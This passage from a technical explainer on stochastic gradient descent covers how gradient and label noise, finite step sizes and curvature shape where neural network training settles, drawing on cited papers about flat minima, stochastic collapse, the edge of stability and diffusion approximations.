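The trace approaches 2, its lowest value on the curve. Without noise, the weights would stay at 2 and 0.5. The number of steps needed to halve the imbalance scales as 1/η² and is about 2.8 million at η = 0.001.

Both weights change a lot in this run, yet apart from the jitter the network gives the same output for every input throughout.

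### What the label-noise theorems prove

The same drift occurs in larger networks. Gradient noise spreads the weights across the valley, which raises the average loss more where the valley is narrow. Moving towards a wider part therefore lowers the average loss, even if the valley floor is level. With label noise and squared loss, the noise variance along an eigendirection with curvature λ is σ²λ/B. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck formula then gives the weights a variance of ησ²/(2B) in every curved direction. This spread raises the average loss by ησ²/(4B) times the trace of the Hessian, so the weights drift along the valley to where the trace is smaller. For the uv network, this argument gives the same halving time as the direct calculation.

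Blanc and colleagues proved a local version in 2020. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the proof as covering about η^−1.6 steps, during which the trace falls by an amount of order η^0.4. For η = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, the trace falls by 0.025 in 2.5 million steps. The natural timescale of the drift is η^−2, or 100 million steps.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to long runs. They start near a point that fits the training data almost perfectly, and prove that label-noise SGD will at some time come close to a stationary point of

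L(θ) + (ησ²/B) R(θ), where R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially as the required closeness increases. When η is small, R is a quarter of the trace. At larger learning rates, R penalises sharp directions more heavily: at η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 10 contributes 39 per cent more to R than to a quarter of the trace, while an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 3 per cent more. The proof requires a smooth network, a learning rate safely below 2 divided by the largest curvature, and a loss whose gradient doesn't fade too quickly near a minimum. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the flattest solution, because a stationary point is only a place where the slope is zero.

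Li and colleagues allow any noise covariance, but only in the limit of a vanishing learning rate. They prove that after T/η² steps of SGD, for any fixed T, the distribution of the weights approaches that of a diffusion confined to the surface of solutions. With label noise, the random part of this diffusion disappears and the weights move smoothly towards a smaller trace. With equal noise in all directions, the weights also move randomly along the surface. The theorem assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks, and that the Hessian has the same number of nonzero eigenvalues everywhere on the surface. Descent from nearby points must also reach the surface, and the limiting diffusion must stay in the region where this holds. Because the result is a limit, it does not show how small η has to be.

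Movement along the surface can also change a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues consider inputs of d numbers, only κ of which affect the target. The model multiplies the j-th number by uⱼ² − vⱼ² and sums the results. With fewer examples than coefficients, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but disagree on new inputs. Full-batch gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. With label noise, the drift removes coefficients that aren't needed to fit the data, and a constant times κ ln d examples suffice if η is small enough and training is long enough. For 10 relevant numbers out of 10,000, κ ln d is about 92. So solutions with equal training loss may or may not behave alike, and we can't tell which from the theorems about drift.

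Damian and colleagues tested the effect by training an 18-layer image classifier (ResNet-18) on the CIFAR-10 pictures. They prepared two solutions that classified every training picture correctly but did poorly on test pictures. One came from full-batch training and had 76 per cent test accuracy. The other came from a network that had first memorised random labels, and had 48 per cent. They then continued training from each solution with SGD, giving each label a 20 per cent chance of being flipped at random. The network that started from the full-batch solution reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the other came within one percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as the trace fell, and the effect was stronger at larger learning rates.

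This is encouraging evidence that label noise can improve a poor solution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the drift. Random label flips also change the average loss, because a classifier has to be less confident to minimize its loss on flipped labels. The starting points were therefore probably not minima of the new loss, so some of the movement may have been ordinary descent on that loss.

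Few people add fresh label noise in practice, but data that the network can't fit exactly have a similar effect. In the uv example, suppose half the training targets are 0.5 and half are 1.5. SGD with a batch size of 1 then follows exactly the dynamics calculated above, with σ = 0.5. If the network can fit every example exactly, the noise in the batch gradient disappears at the solution and so does the drift.

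### Does training drift towards low noise?

*SGD's Bias* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the broader claim that SGD tends to drift towards regions of weight space with low gradient noise. The analogy is a grain of pollen in water that is hotter at one end. The grain moves quickly through the hot water and slowly through the cold, so it spends more time in the cold.

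The mathematical argument rewrites the Fokker–Planck equation. Let D = ηC/2, and expand the derivative of the product DP:

∂P/∂t = ∇·[(∇L + ∇·D)P + D∇P]

Here ∇·D is a vector that measures how the noise changes with the parameters; its i-th entry is Σⱼ ∂Dᵢⱼ/∂θⱼ. It appears next to ∇L and affects the density in the same way, so the noise adds a second drift, −∇·D, to the downhill drift −∇L.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that differences in diffusion don't always cause differences in concentration. Air molecules move slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, but at a uniform temperature the air in the gaps is no denser than in the rest of the room. He wondered whether it matters if we evaluate the noise at the start or the end of a random step.

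In reply, johnswentworth described a random walk along a row of states, in which the walker moves left or right with equal probability but leaves some states sooner than others. In equilibrium, as many walkers must cross from one state to its neighbour as cross back. If walkers leave one state at half the rate they leave its neighbour, that state must hold twice as many walkers. Molecules enter the rock pile no faster than they leave it, whereas hot molecules enter a cold region faster than cold ones leave. Byrnes replied that this made sense.

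He was right to ask whether the noise depends on where a step starts or where it ends, because the two cases lead to different densities. SGD computes the gradient at the current weights and then moves, so the size of the noise depends on where the step starts. On a level loss in one dimension, the density then becomes proportional to 1/D. If the noise depended on the destination instead, the density would be uniform, like that of the air in the rock pile.

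The word "drift" can still be misleading, because on a level loss the average of the weights over many runs doesn't move. Most runs move towards the side with less noise, while a few move a long way in the other direction. In the discussion, johnswentworth made a similar point.

For the uv network, −∇·D equals −(ησ²/2)(u, v), which is a pull straight towards the origin. The slope of the loss keeps uv close to 1, and the rest of the pull shrinks u² − v² at the rate calculated earlier. The extra drift therefore accounts for all the movement along the curve in this example.

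But this doesn't mean that every SGD run ends up in a region of low noise. Damian and colleagues repeated their local analysis for arbitrary noise and found that the parameters drift in a direction that reduces a weighted sum of curvatures. The weighting depends on the noise and the Hessian at the current point, so it changes as the parameters move, and no single quantity has to fall throughout training. They also constructed an example in which ordinary minibatch SGD cycles forever, so it can't be moving steadily towards lower noise. The theorems therefore support johnswentworth's drift term, but they don't show that SGD always moves towards regions of low noise. They also don't support his suspicion, which he offered without evidence, that the drift favours modular networks.

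### When low noise means a sharp solution

Even where SGD does reduce noise, it may not reduce curvature. The label-noise results above concern networks with a single output, for which the two go together. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices, with any number of outputs. They start from earlier work suggesting that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

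L(θ) + (η/4) × (average squared length of the batch gradient)

Among solutions with equal loss, this objective favours those with the smallest gradient fluctuations. Xu and colleagues proved that, as η tends to zero, all its minima have the same Hessian trace. The data and the label noise determine that trace, whatever the starting weights. It's the smallest trace of any solution only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction. Otherwise the favoured solutions are sharper than the flattest one, and they can be arbitrarily sharp if the noise is uneven enough.

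Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is trained to copy its inputs. The label noise has standard deviation 1 for the first output and 10 for the second. One of the favoured solutions gives each output its own hidden unit. An error in the second output changes the weights from both hidden units to that output, by amounts proportional to the units' activity. Fluctuations are therefore smaller if the first hidden unit, which feeds only the less noisy output, has low activity. Its incoming weight is about 0.38, and its outgoing weight is about 2.67 to keep their product at 1. This unequal pair is sharp for the same reason as u = 2 and v = 0.5. Xu and colleagues' formula gives a trace of 18.7 for the network, compared with 8 for the flattest solution. With equal noise in both outputs, SGD would settle on the solution with trace 8.

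In experiments with linear networks, simple nonlinear networks, recurrent networks and transformers, more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions. When the researchers switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through, the sharpening stopped, which is good evidence that gradient noise caused it. They suggest that language models may sharpen for a similar reason, since words such as "the" are much easier to predict than most nouns and verbs, but they didn't test this on real text.

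The theory describes where training should end, but not the path it takes. Its starting assumption also can't hold for every network, because a process that always minimised a fixed objective could not cycle as in Damian and colleagues' example. Xu and colleagues say that larger learning rates might suppress the sharpening. Still, their result explains how noise can lead to flat solutions in some experiments and sharp ones in others.

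### Collapse onto simpler networks

SGD cannot leave some regions of weight space once it enters them. Suppose a hidden neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function gives zero for a zero input. The gradient for each of these parameters is then zero on every example, so SGD never changes them. Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call such regions invariant sets in *Stochastic Collapse*. A network in an invariant set is equivalent to a smaller network, with one neuron removed or two merged.

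Noise can pull the weights towards these sets even when the slope of the loss pushes them away. A number multiplied at each step by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability, grows on average by 5 per cent per step. But one multiplication of each kind gives a factor of 0.9, so after 100 steps the number has typically shrunk to about 0.005 of its starting value. SGD can behave the same way near an invariant set, because the noise there shrinks in proportion to the distance from the set.

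In one dimension, with the invariant set at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues prove that nearby weights are attracted to it if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

and not if the sum is negative. The curvature L″(0) can be negative, so strong enough noise can hold the weights at a maximum of the loss. In many dimensions, they have a condition that guarantees attraction, but attraction may also occur when it fails.

The uv network has an invariant set at u = v = 0, where it outputs zero. If the target is y instead of 1, the network collapses to this point when ησ²/2 > |y|. With η = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the left side is 0.00625, so the network would collapse for a target of 0.005 but not for a target of 1. At this learning rate, it would collapse for a target of 1 only if σ exceeded 6.3. Noise therefore removes weak patterns and leaves strong ones, which helps if the weak patterns are mostly accidents of the training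 data.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They counted a neuron as vanished if its weights were below 10 per cent of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than about 10 per cent. After 100,000 steps or more, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts, but changes in batch size had no such simple effect. If only the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, mattered, smaller batches should have had the same effect as higher learning rates.

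Chen and colleagues also trained networks at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 at different times. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, but networks that stayed at the high rate for longer finished with better test accuracy and fewer independent neurons. They think a longer noisy phase brings more neurons close to an invariant set, where they take a long time to regrow after the learning rate drops. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't separate the loss of neurons from other effects of the longer phase.

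Weights that are exactly zero in this way stay at zero in later training, even with new data or a new loss, because the argument depends only on the architecture. A neuron whose weights are only close to zero can recover, though it may need many steps.

### Movement after the loss has settled

Large networks keep moving after their performance has settled. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five standard image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more passes through the data. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, while the distance from the starting weights kept growing. After k steps, the square of this distance was proportional to kᶜ, for some fixed power c. Independent random steps would give c = 1, and physicists call growth with any other power anomalous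 diffusion.

Kunin and colleagues trace the unusual power to the structure of the noise and the Hessian, together with momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries part of each step into the next. With momentum, the weights behave like a particle with mass and can overshoot the minimum and swing back. The researchers observed oscillations in ResNet-18's movement along its sharpest directions, and these were out of step with one another.

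This is clear evidence that the networks kept moving, but weaker evidence that they moved among equally good solutions. Along directions with slight curvature, the parameters approach their long-run spread so slowly that the networks may have been spreading out around one minimum for the whole experiment.

More direct evidence comes from small networks whose equally good solutions we can write down. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studies networks whose internal response to a given input changes over time while performance stays the same. Neuroscientists see the same thing in animals and call it representational drift. One of the networks is a linear autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct its input from a narrow hidden layer. If we rotate the hidden activity and adjust the outgoing weights to match, the output doesn't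 change, so rotating one best solution in this way always gives another.

The noise comes from the parts of the input that the network has learned to ignore. An autoencoder with p hidden units keeps the p directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. The discarded part still causes an error on each example, and the error changes the weights. These changes first push the weights off the set of solutions, and the resulting fluctuations then make them wander along it. For inputs with n dimensions, where the ignored directions each have a small variance q and the others have variance 1, the rate of drift is approximately

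η³q²(p − 1)(n − p)/32

Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times faster. This drift is slower than the η² drift caused by label noise, and it doesn't lead toward any particular solution. It depends on noise that moves the weights off the set of solutions, because in this case the noise along the set is zero at a solution. In general, the network and the data determine whether there is any noise in zero-curvature directions.

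Pashakhanloo tested the predictions on handwritten digits reduced to 20 dimensions. As the hidden layer grew, the drift first sped up, because there were more ways to rotate the activity, and then slowed, stopping at 20 units, when the network no longer ignored any part of the input. The measurements agreed closely with the theory. In a supervised linear network, the drift rate was proportional to the fourth power of the weight decay, a term that steadily shrinks the weights. Without weight decay, that network could fit its task exactly, so no noise would cause drift.

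The derivations cover only linear networks and small learning rates, but a simulation of a small ReLU network gave a similar result. The network was trained to output a position on a ring and ignore several inputs of pure noise. Each hidden unit responded to a particular part of the ring. As training continued, the units swapped the parts they responded to, while the network's output remained almost perfectly accurate. The units swapped faster when the noise in the ignored inputs was stronger.

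## The view that finite steps, more than noise, shape training

The diffusion equation replaces SGD's discrete steps with continuous drift and noise, so it leaves out any effect that occurs because a step is too large. Some researchers think these finite steps cause much of what people attribute to noise. Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, yet it also leaves sharp minima if the learning rate is large enough. On this view, the learning rate limits how sharp a solution can be, and noise mainly lowers that limit.

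### The exact variance in one direction

Take one eigendirection with curvature λ > 0 again, where x is the distance from the minimum and c is the variance of the gradient noise. One SGD step gives

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)xₖ − ηξₖ

Each batch's noise is independent of the current position, so the variances add:

vₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)²vₖ + η²c

In the long run the variance stops changing, which requires v[1 − (1 − ηλ)²] = η²c. The bracket equals ηλ(2 − ηλ), so

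v = ηc/(λ(2 − ηλ))

The diffusion equation gave ηc/(2λ). The exact value is larger by a factor of 2/(2 − ηλ).

| ηλ | Share of x kept after one step | Exact variance ÷ diffusion value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 20 |
| 2 | −1 | unbounded |

At ηλ = 1, each step moves the weights to the bottom of the valley and adds one new kick, so the variance is that of a single kick, η²c. The diffusion formula gives half of this. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the bottom. At 1.9, nine tenths of the displacement survives with its sign reversed, so the effects of earlier kicks accumulate. At 2 these effects never decay, and beyond 2 the weights swing further out at every step even without noise. In the diffusion equation, the downhill drift never carries the weights past the bottom, however steep the valley.

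Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the long-run variance for all directions at once. They assume a quadratic loss and a finite long-run noise covariance, but the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian or constant. With the idealised SGD noise c = λ/B, the variance becomes η/(B(2 − ηλ)), so runs no longer spread equally in every direction. For η = 0.01 and B = 32, the standard deviation is still 0.0125 where λ = 0.001 but 0.056 where λ = 190.

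Momentum weakens the effect. In Liu and colleagues' formula, momentum of strength μ changes ηλ in the correction factor to ηλ/(1 + μ). With μ = 0.9, a common choice, the variance becomes unbounded at ηλ = 3.8, compared with 2 without momentum. At ηλ = 1.9, the diffusion formula for momentum is wrong by a factor of 2 instead of 20.

### Checking the diffusion equation against real training

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, developed the mathematical basis for approximating SGD, on average, with the diffusion equation. Such proofs don't guarantee accuracy at practical learning rates, as the first section noted. Checking the equation by direct simulation would require far too much computation, because it involves calculating the full gradient and the noise covariance at many tiny intervals. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021),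 in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a test that requires less computation.

The Stochastic Variance Amplified Gradient (SVAG) method draws two independent batches at each step. It multiplies one gradient by (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and the other by (1 − √(2l − 1))/2, adds them, and uses a learning rate of η/l instead of η. For l = 8, the two factors are about 2.44 and −1.44. The factors sum to 1, which preserves the average gradient, and their squares sum to l, which makes the noise covariance l times larger. Over l of these shorter steps, the weights receive the same average update and the same noise variance as in one SGD step. Setting l = 1 gives ordinary SGD. As l grows with η fixed, the runs approach the diffusion equation, so if a result stays the same as l increases, the diffusion equation is good enough for that result.

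Li, Malladi and Arora trained a 32-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with values of l up to 32. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves for all values of l followed SGD's closely. At a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, which have the same ratio η/B, the curves converged to a path different from SGD's, and SGD's accuracy fell while the diffusion equation's stayed good.

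Geometry explains the failure in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, so the gradient is at right angles to the weight vector and every step makes that vector longer. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step adds η²(G + N) to its squared length on average, where G is the squared length of the full gradient and N is the total noise variance. The diffusion equation includes only the N term, because it divides the downhill movement into infinitely many tiny steps whose squared lengths sum to zero. Weight decay eventually balances the growth, but at a different length for SGD than for the diffusion equation.

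The paper's theorem covers the steady state that such networks reach at a constant learning rate. If N is smaller than G, SGD and the diffusion equation can't agree to within a factor of √2 on all three of the squared weight length, G and N. Larger batches reduce N, so the theorem also limits the linear scaling rule, which multiplies both η and B by κ. This kind of agreement must fail once κ exceeds 2(1 + N/G). For example, if N/G is 9 at a batch size of 128, it must fail above a batch size of 2,560. Li, Malladi and Arora measured N/G in ordinary runs of three image classifiers and found that the predicted limits were close to the batch sizes at which test error began to rise.

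They also show, with a constructed example, that the linear scaling rule can hold where the diffusion equation fails. Evidence that the rule works, such as Smith and colleagues' matching loss curves, therefore supports the equation less strongly than a successful SVAG test does.

### The equations for Adam

Adam needs its own diffusion equation. Malladi and colleagues first treat RMSprop, a simpler optimiser that also divides each weight's gradient by its typical size but doesn't average gradients over several steps. Its equation is

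dθ = −P⁻¹(∇L dt + σ₀√S dW), du = c₂(diag S − u) dt

As before, S is the covariance of single-example gradients. The list u holds a running estimate of each weight's noise variance, which moves towards the true variance at rate c₂. The matrix P has one entry per weight, equal to σ₀√u plus a small constant that prevents division by zero, where σ₀ is η/√B. Adam's equation has a third list for the running average of the gradient. Both equations hold only when the noise is much larger than the gradient. When the gradient is much larger than the noise, no diffusion equation of this type exists.

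To keep the equation the same when the batch size grows by a factor κ, the learning rate must grow by √κ, as the first section explained. The rule also multiplies 1 − β by κ for both β₁ and β₂, the settings that control how slowly Adam's running averages change. For example, a batch 16 times larger needs a learning rate 4 times larger and a β₂ of 0.984 instead of 0.999. If β₁ starts at 0.9, it falls to zero when the batch size grows tenfold and becomes negative beyond that, so the starting settings limit how far an engineer can follow the rule.

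On CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 under this rule changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Malladi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on Wikipedia and books, and a 12-layer GPT on Wikipedia text. The small-batch and large-batch versions differed by at most 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On an image classifier, an Adam version of SVAG matched ordinary Adam in accuracy, gradient size and total noise, and the team reports similar results for language models. These results are fairly good evidence that the diffusion equation accurately predicts average performance under Adam, though the language models date from 2022 and are small by current standards.

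### Minima where SGD cannot stay

The escape theory estimates how long a network that has settled in a sharp minimum stays there. But SGD may never settle in one. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) points out that, in practice, SGD doesn't explicitly escape from minima. If large steps make a sharp minimum unstable, training can end at a flat one without crossing a barrier.

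Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, develop this idea for networks trained with squared loss that can fit all their training data. SGD has no noise at a zero-loss solution, so it stays there if it lands there exactly, but a small push away brings the noise back. To define stability, they replace the network with its linear approximation near the minimum. The minimum is linearly stable if, under this approximation, the average loss after such a push stays within a constant multiple of its starting value.

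Their bound comes from looking only at the loss that the noise adds in one step. Near the minimum that addition averages (η²/2) times the trace of HC. Because C grows with the loss and is largest in sharp directions, this is at least

(μ₀η²/B) ‖H‖² L

Here μ₀ measures how strongly the noise lines up with the curvature, and ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If the factor in front of L is more than 1, the average loss grows at every step, so a stable minimum must satisfy

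‖H‖ ≤ √(B/μ₀)/η

With η = 0.1, B = 32 and μ₀ = 1, the norm can be at most about 57. Full-batch descent only requires each eigenvalue to be at most 2/η, or 20 here. With a million weights, that would allow a norm of up to 20,000.

At a minimum whose norm is twice the bound, the average loss at least quadruples with each step. A loss of 0.0001 then reaches 1 in about seven steps, as long as the linear approximation holds. The escape time here grows only with the logarithm of the barrier height, whereas in Kramers-style formulas it grows exponentially with the height.

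Wu and colleagues tested this by training networks with full-batch descent until they nearly converged, then switching to SGD at the same learning rate. The loss rose sharply within ten steps in all the small models they tried and in two deep image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 and ResNet-110. The final norms of ordinary SGD solutions stayed below the bound. They were close to it for VGG-16 and VGG-19, and closer at smaller batch sizes.

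The switch is good evidence that SGD can't stay at some minima where full-batch descent can. Wu and colleagues take the speed of escape as evidence against the diffusion account, but Kramers' problem is about a particle leaving a valley where it would otherwise stay. The full-batch solutions were unstable under SGD from the start, so the experiment doesn't measure how often SGD leaves a stable minimum. Noise also drives this instability, because the minima were stable without it at these learning rates.

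Even in a single direction, the diffusion equation can remain stable at curvatures where SGD is unstable. Suppose the noise variance c grows with the loss, as Mori and colleagues found, so that c = λ²x²/B, where λ is the curvature, x is the distance from the minimum and B is the batch size. Each SGD step with learning rate η then multiplies the variance of x by (1 − ηλ)² + η²λ²/B. This factor exceeds 1, making SGD unstable, when ηλ is above 2B/(B + 1), or 1.94 for B = 32. The diffusion equation with the same noise becomes unstable only when ηλ exceeds 2B, or 64, so it allows curvatures about 33 times higher than SGD does.

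### The edge of stability

Real networks train close to this limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue during full-batch gradient descent. It tends to rise during training (progressive sharpening) until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. On a quadratic surface, a curvature above 2/η would make the weights diverge, so some non-quadratic feature of the loss must bring the curvature back down.

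The uv network from the last section shows how. Suppose it is trained by full-batch descent on the target 1, with no label noise, starting at u = 2 and v = 0.5, where the curvature is 4.25. At η = 0.5, descent is stable only when the curvature is below 2/η = 4, so after a tiny nudge uv oscillates around 1 with growing amplitude. Each step shrinks the imbalance u² − v² by a fraction η²r², where r is the error uv − 1, and so lowers the curvature. Once the curvature is below 4, the oscillations die away. The weights settle near u = 1.86 and v = 0.54, with a curvature of about 3.75.

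Label noise at η = 0.05 took the same network to a curvature of 2, although a curvature of 4.25 is far below the ceiling of 40 at that learning rate. Large steps alone stop flattening the solution soon after it becomes stable, while steady noise keeps moving it. Noise and overshooting both make the weights swing across a valley, and these swings push the weights along the valley towards a wider part.

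Under SGD, the largest eigenvalue usually levels off below 2/η, and further below with smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose that a different quantity settles at 2/η. Each batch has its own loss surface, with its own gradient and Hessian. Their batch sharpness is the curvature of that surface along that gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on batches that have large gradients:

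E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H come from the same batch. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near it across a range of learning rates and batch sizes, while the ordinary largest eigenvalue settled below 2/η.

SGD's noisy gradients make it oscillate even on a gentle slope, so oscillation alone doesn't show that curvature is limiting training. Andreyev and Beneventano separated the two causes by changing the learning rate or batch size partway through a run. Changes that enlarged the oscillations led to sudden jumps in the loss only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. Before that, the weights only oscillated more. This is strong evidence that SGD has a curvature limit of its own. Noise is part of that limit, since the gap between the two measures of sharpness depends on batch size.

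### Equations that keep the step size

*Stochastic learning flow*, a set of equations from 2026, combines overshooting and noise in one continuous description. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, follow the average position of many runs and the spread around it. Leaving out a small inertial term, the spread along one direction with constant curvature obeys

dv/dt = −2λv + ηλ²v + ηc

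The diffusion equation has the first and last terms but not the middle one, which comes from overshooting. Setting the right side to zero gives the exact variance ηc/(λ(2 − ηλ)). Without noise, the spread shrinks when λ is below 2/η and grows when it is above.

The average position moves downhill on the loss plus half the trace of VH, where V is the covariance of the weights across runs. The second part is the extra loss caused by the spread, so it pushes the weights towards lower curvature. Along the sharpest direction, the curvature then changes at roughly

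dλ/dt = a − ½gv

where a is the rate of progressive sharpening and g is the squared length of the gradient of λ. If λ rises above 2/η, the spread v grows until it pushes λ back down. The two equations balance at λ = 2/η and v = 2a/g. This recovers self-stabilisation, an explanation of the edge of stability that Damian and colleagues published in 2023. It also recovers the central flow that Cohen and colleagues described in 2025, a smooth path through the middle of the oscillations. Central flow assumes that λ stays at 2/η and works out the oscillation needed to hold it there, whereas Schmid and Murray also describe how training reaches that point.

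Differences between batches lower the ceiling. A batch with curvature h along the direction multiplies a displacement by 1 − ηh. If κλ² is the variance of the curvature across single examples, the average of (1 − ηh)² is 1 − 2ηλ + η²λ²(1 + κ/B), which is below 1 only if

λ < 2/(η(1 + κ/B))

With κ = B, the ceiling is half its full-batch value. Earlier work on linear stability had found the same threshold. This threshold applies to the average squared displacement, which a few extreme runs can dominate, so a typical run can stay bounded somewhat above 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, instead keep the threshold at 2/η and say that noise added to the gradient holds the curvature below it. Schmid and Murray object that competing accounts consider only the sharpest direction, while batch noise also spreads the weights in other directions.

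They tested their equations on very small networks. The first was a linear network with 8 weights, which they trained 800 times from the same starting point. The equations predicted its average loss curve much better than noise-free descent with infinitely small steps did, especially at high learning rates and small batch sizes. However, the equations overestimated the peaks in the spread, and the error grew as batches shrank.

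The second network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Over 200 steps from a partly trained network, the equations predicted the average weights of 256 runs to within sampling error. At low and moderate noise, they also predicted the total variance to within 10 per cent. They failed at high noise, when a few runs strayed much further than the rest.

These results support the equations where the spread is nearly Gaussian, but the learning curves were compared with noise-free descent, not with solutions of the diffusion equation. The tests therefore don't show how much the extra term improves predictions. Nobody can yet run the equations on a large network, because they need a full covariance matrix with one row and one column per weight.

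### Training with less noise

Li, Malladi and Arora found that removing the noise from SGD lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's test accuracy by nearly 14 points. If finite steps shaped training more than noise does, the loss should have been small. They trained the classifier in three ways, all with a learning rate of 0.8 that dropped to 0.08 late in training. SGD with a batch size of 125 reached 89.4 per cent test accuracy, and full-batch descent reached 75.5 per cent. Full-batch descent with added Gaussian noise, matched to SGD's covariance, reached 89.3 per cent.

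In 2021, however, Geiping and colleagues reported full-batch training that matched SGD on CIFAR-10, using explicit penalties in the loss to replace the effect of the noise. The two results are compatible, because removing noise can hurt training even if something else can take its place. Neither result shows that large steps alone are enough.

Noise may matter even less when the network trains on each example only once. In 2023, Vyas and colleagues studied single-pass training on images and text, and found that small batches gave no advantage except that each step took less computation. They described SGD in this regime as taking noisy steps along the path of noise-free descent. Large language models train on most of their pretraining text at most a few times, so this finding may describe pretraining better than the CIFAR-10 experiments do. Fine-tuning on a small data set often repeats examples,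 so it is closer to the setting where noise made a difference.

### Are large kicks common?

A different objection is that noise matters but the diffusion equation uses the wrong kind. If gradient noise has heavy tails, occasional very large noise could carry the weights out of a valley in one jump. Escape would then depend mainly on the valley's width rather than the height of its walls. Simsekli and colleagues based their evidence for heavy tails on noise pooled across different weights, while Xie and colleagues, in their reply, compared noise across different batches.

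Pooling noise values from different weights can make Gaussian noise look heavy-tailed. Suppose every weight's noise is exactly Gaussian across batches, with standard deviation 10 for one weight in a hundred and 1 for the rest. About one pooled value in 300 is then above 10 in magnitude, compared with roughly one in a trillion for a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. Li, Malladi and Arora prove that the measurement Simsekli and colleagues used can produce this error, because it was designed for single numbers, not vectors.

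Measuring noise across weights can show that some weights are much noisier than others, which matters for predicting where training will move them, but not whether any one weight occasionally receives an enormous kick. Measuring noise across batches can test that directly, but a sample of ordinary batches may miss very rare kicks, and a result from a small digit classifier may not hold for a language model.

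In the matched-noise experiment, Gaussian noise did as well as SGD's own, which suggests that the dispute matters little for accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10. It matters more for waiting times, which depend on rare events. The weights can also develop heavy tails when the gradient noise has none, because each batch multiplies a displacement by its own factor, 1 − ηh, and a chance run of factors with large magnitude can make the displacement very large. Schmid and Murray link the failures of their equations at high noise to this effect.

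### Where the diffusion equation still works

The successful SVAG runs used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, values people might use in practice. Diffusion predictions of average accuracy can therefore hold for large steps. But accuracy is a coarse measure, and a diffusion model could predict it correctly while getting the network's sharpest curvature wrong. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that SGD and its diffusion models differ qualitatively, citing evidence about where the curvature settles.

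Most directions in a trained network have small curvature, and there the diffusion formula for the variance is nearly exact. With η = 0.01, the variance it gives is 5 per cent too low for λ = 10 and only 0.0005 per cent too low for λ = 0.001. The large errors occur in the few directions where λ is close to 2/η.

Those errors can still affect movement in flat directions. In the uv network, jitter across the valley pushes the weights along it at a rate proportional to the jitter's variance. If the true variance is 20 times the diffusion value, the push is also 20 times as strong as the diffusion theory predicts. Damian and colleagues' label-noise penalty R includes this correction. The ratio of the exact variance to the diffusion value is 2/(2 − ηλ), and the derivative of R with respect to an eigenvalue λ is a quarter of that ratio.

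## Whether the flattest directions move

The finite-step corrections disappear in the flattest directions, but the diffusion theory's formula for the long-run variance, ηc/(2λ), is undefined when the gradient noise c and the curvature λ are both zero. If noise is strictly proportional to curvature, a direction with no curvature has no noise, so the weights don't move along it. If a little noise remains, nothing pulls the weights back, and their variance grows without limit, reaching kη²c after k steps. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the typical displacement is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.1 after a million.

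Both situations are easy to construct. In the uv network, moving along the curve uv = 1 changes no output, so it changes no example's loss, and the noise along the curve is zero. If a training set instead has two examples whose losses along some direction are x and −x, the average loss is constant along that direction, but SGD with a batch size of 1 moves the weights by η one way or the other at every step.

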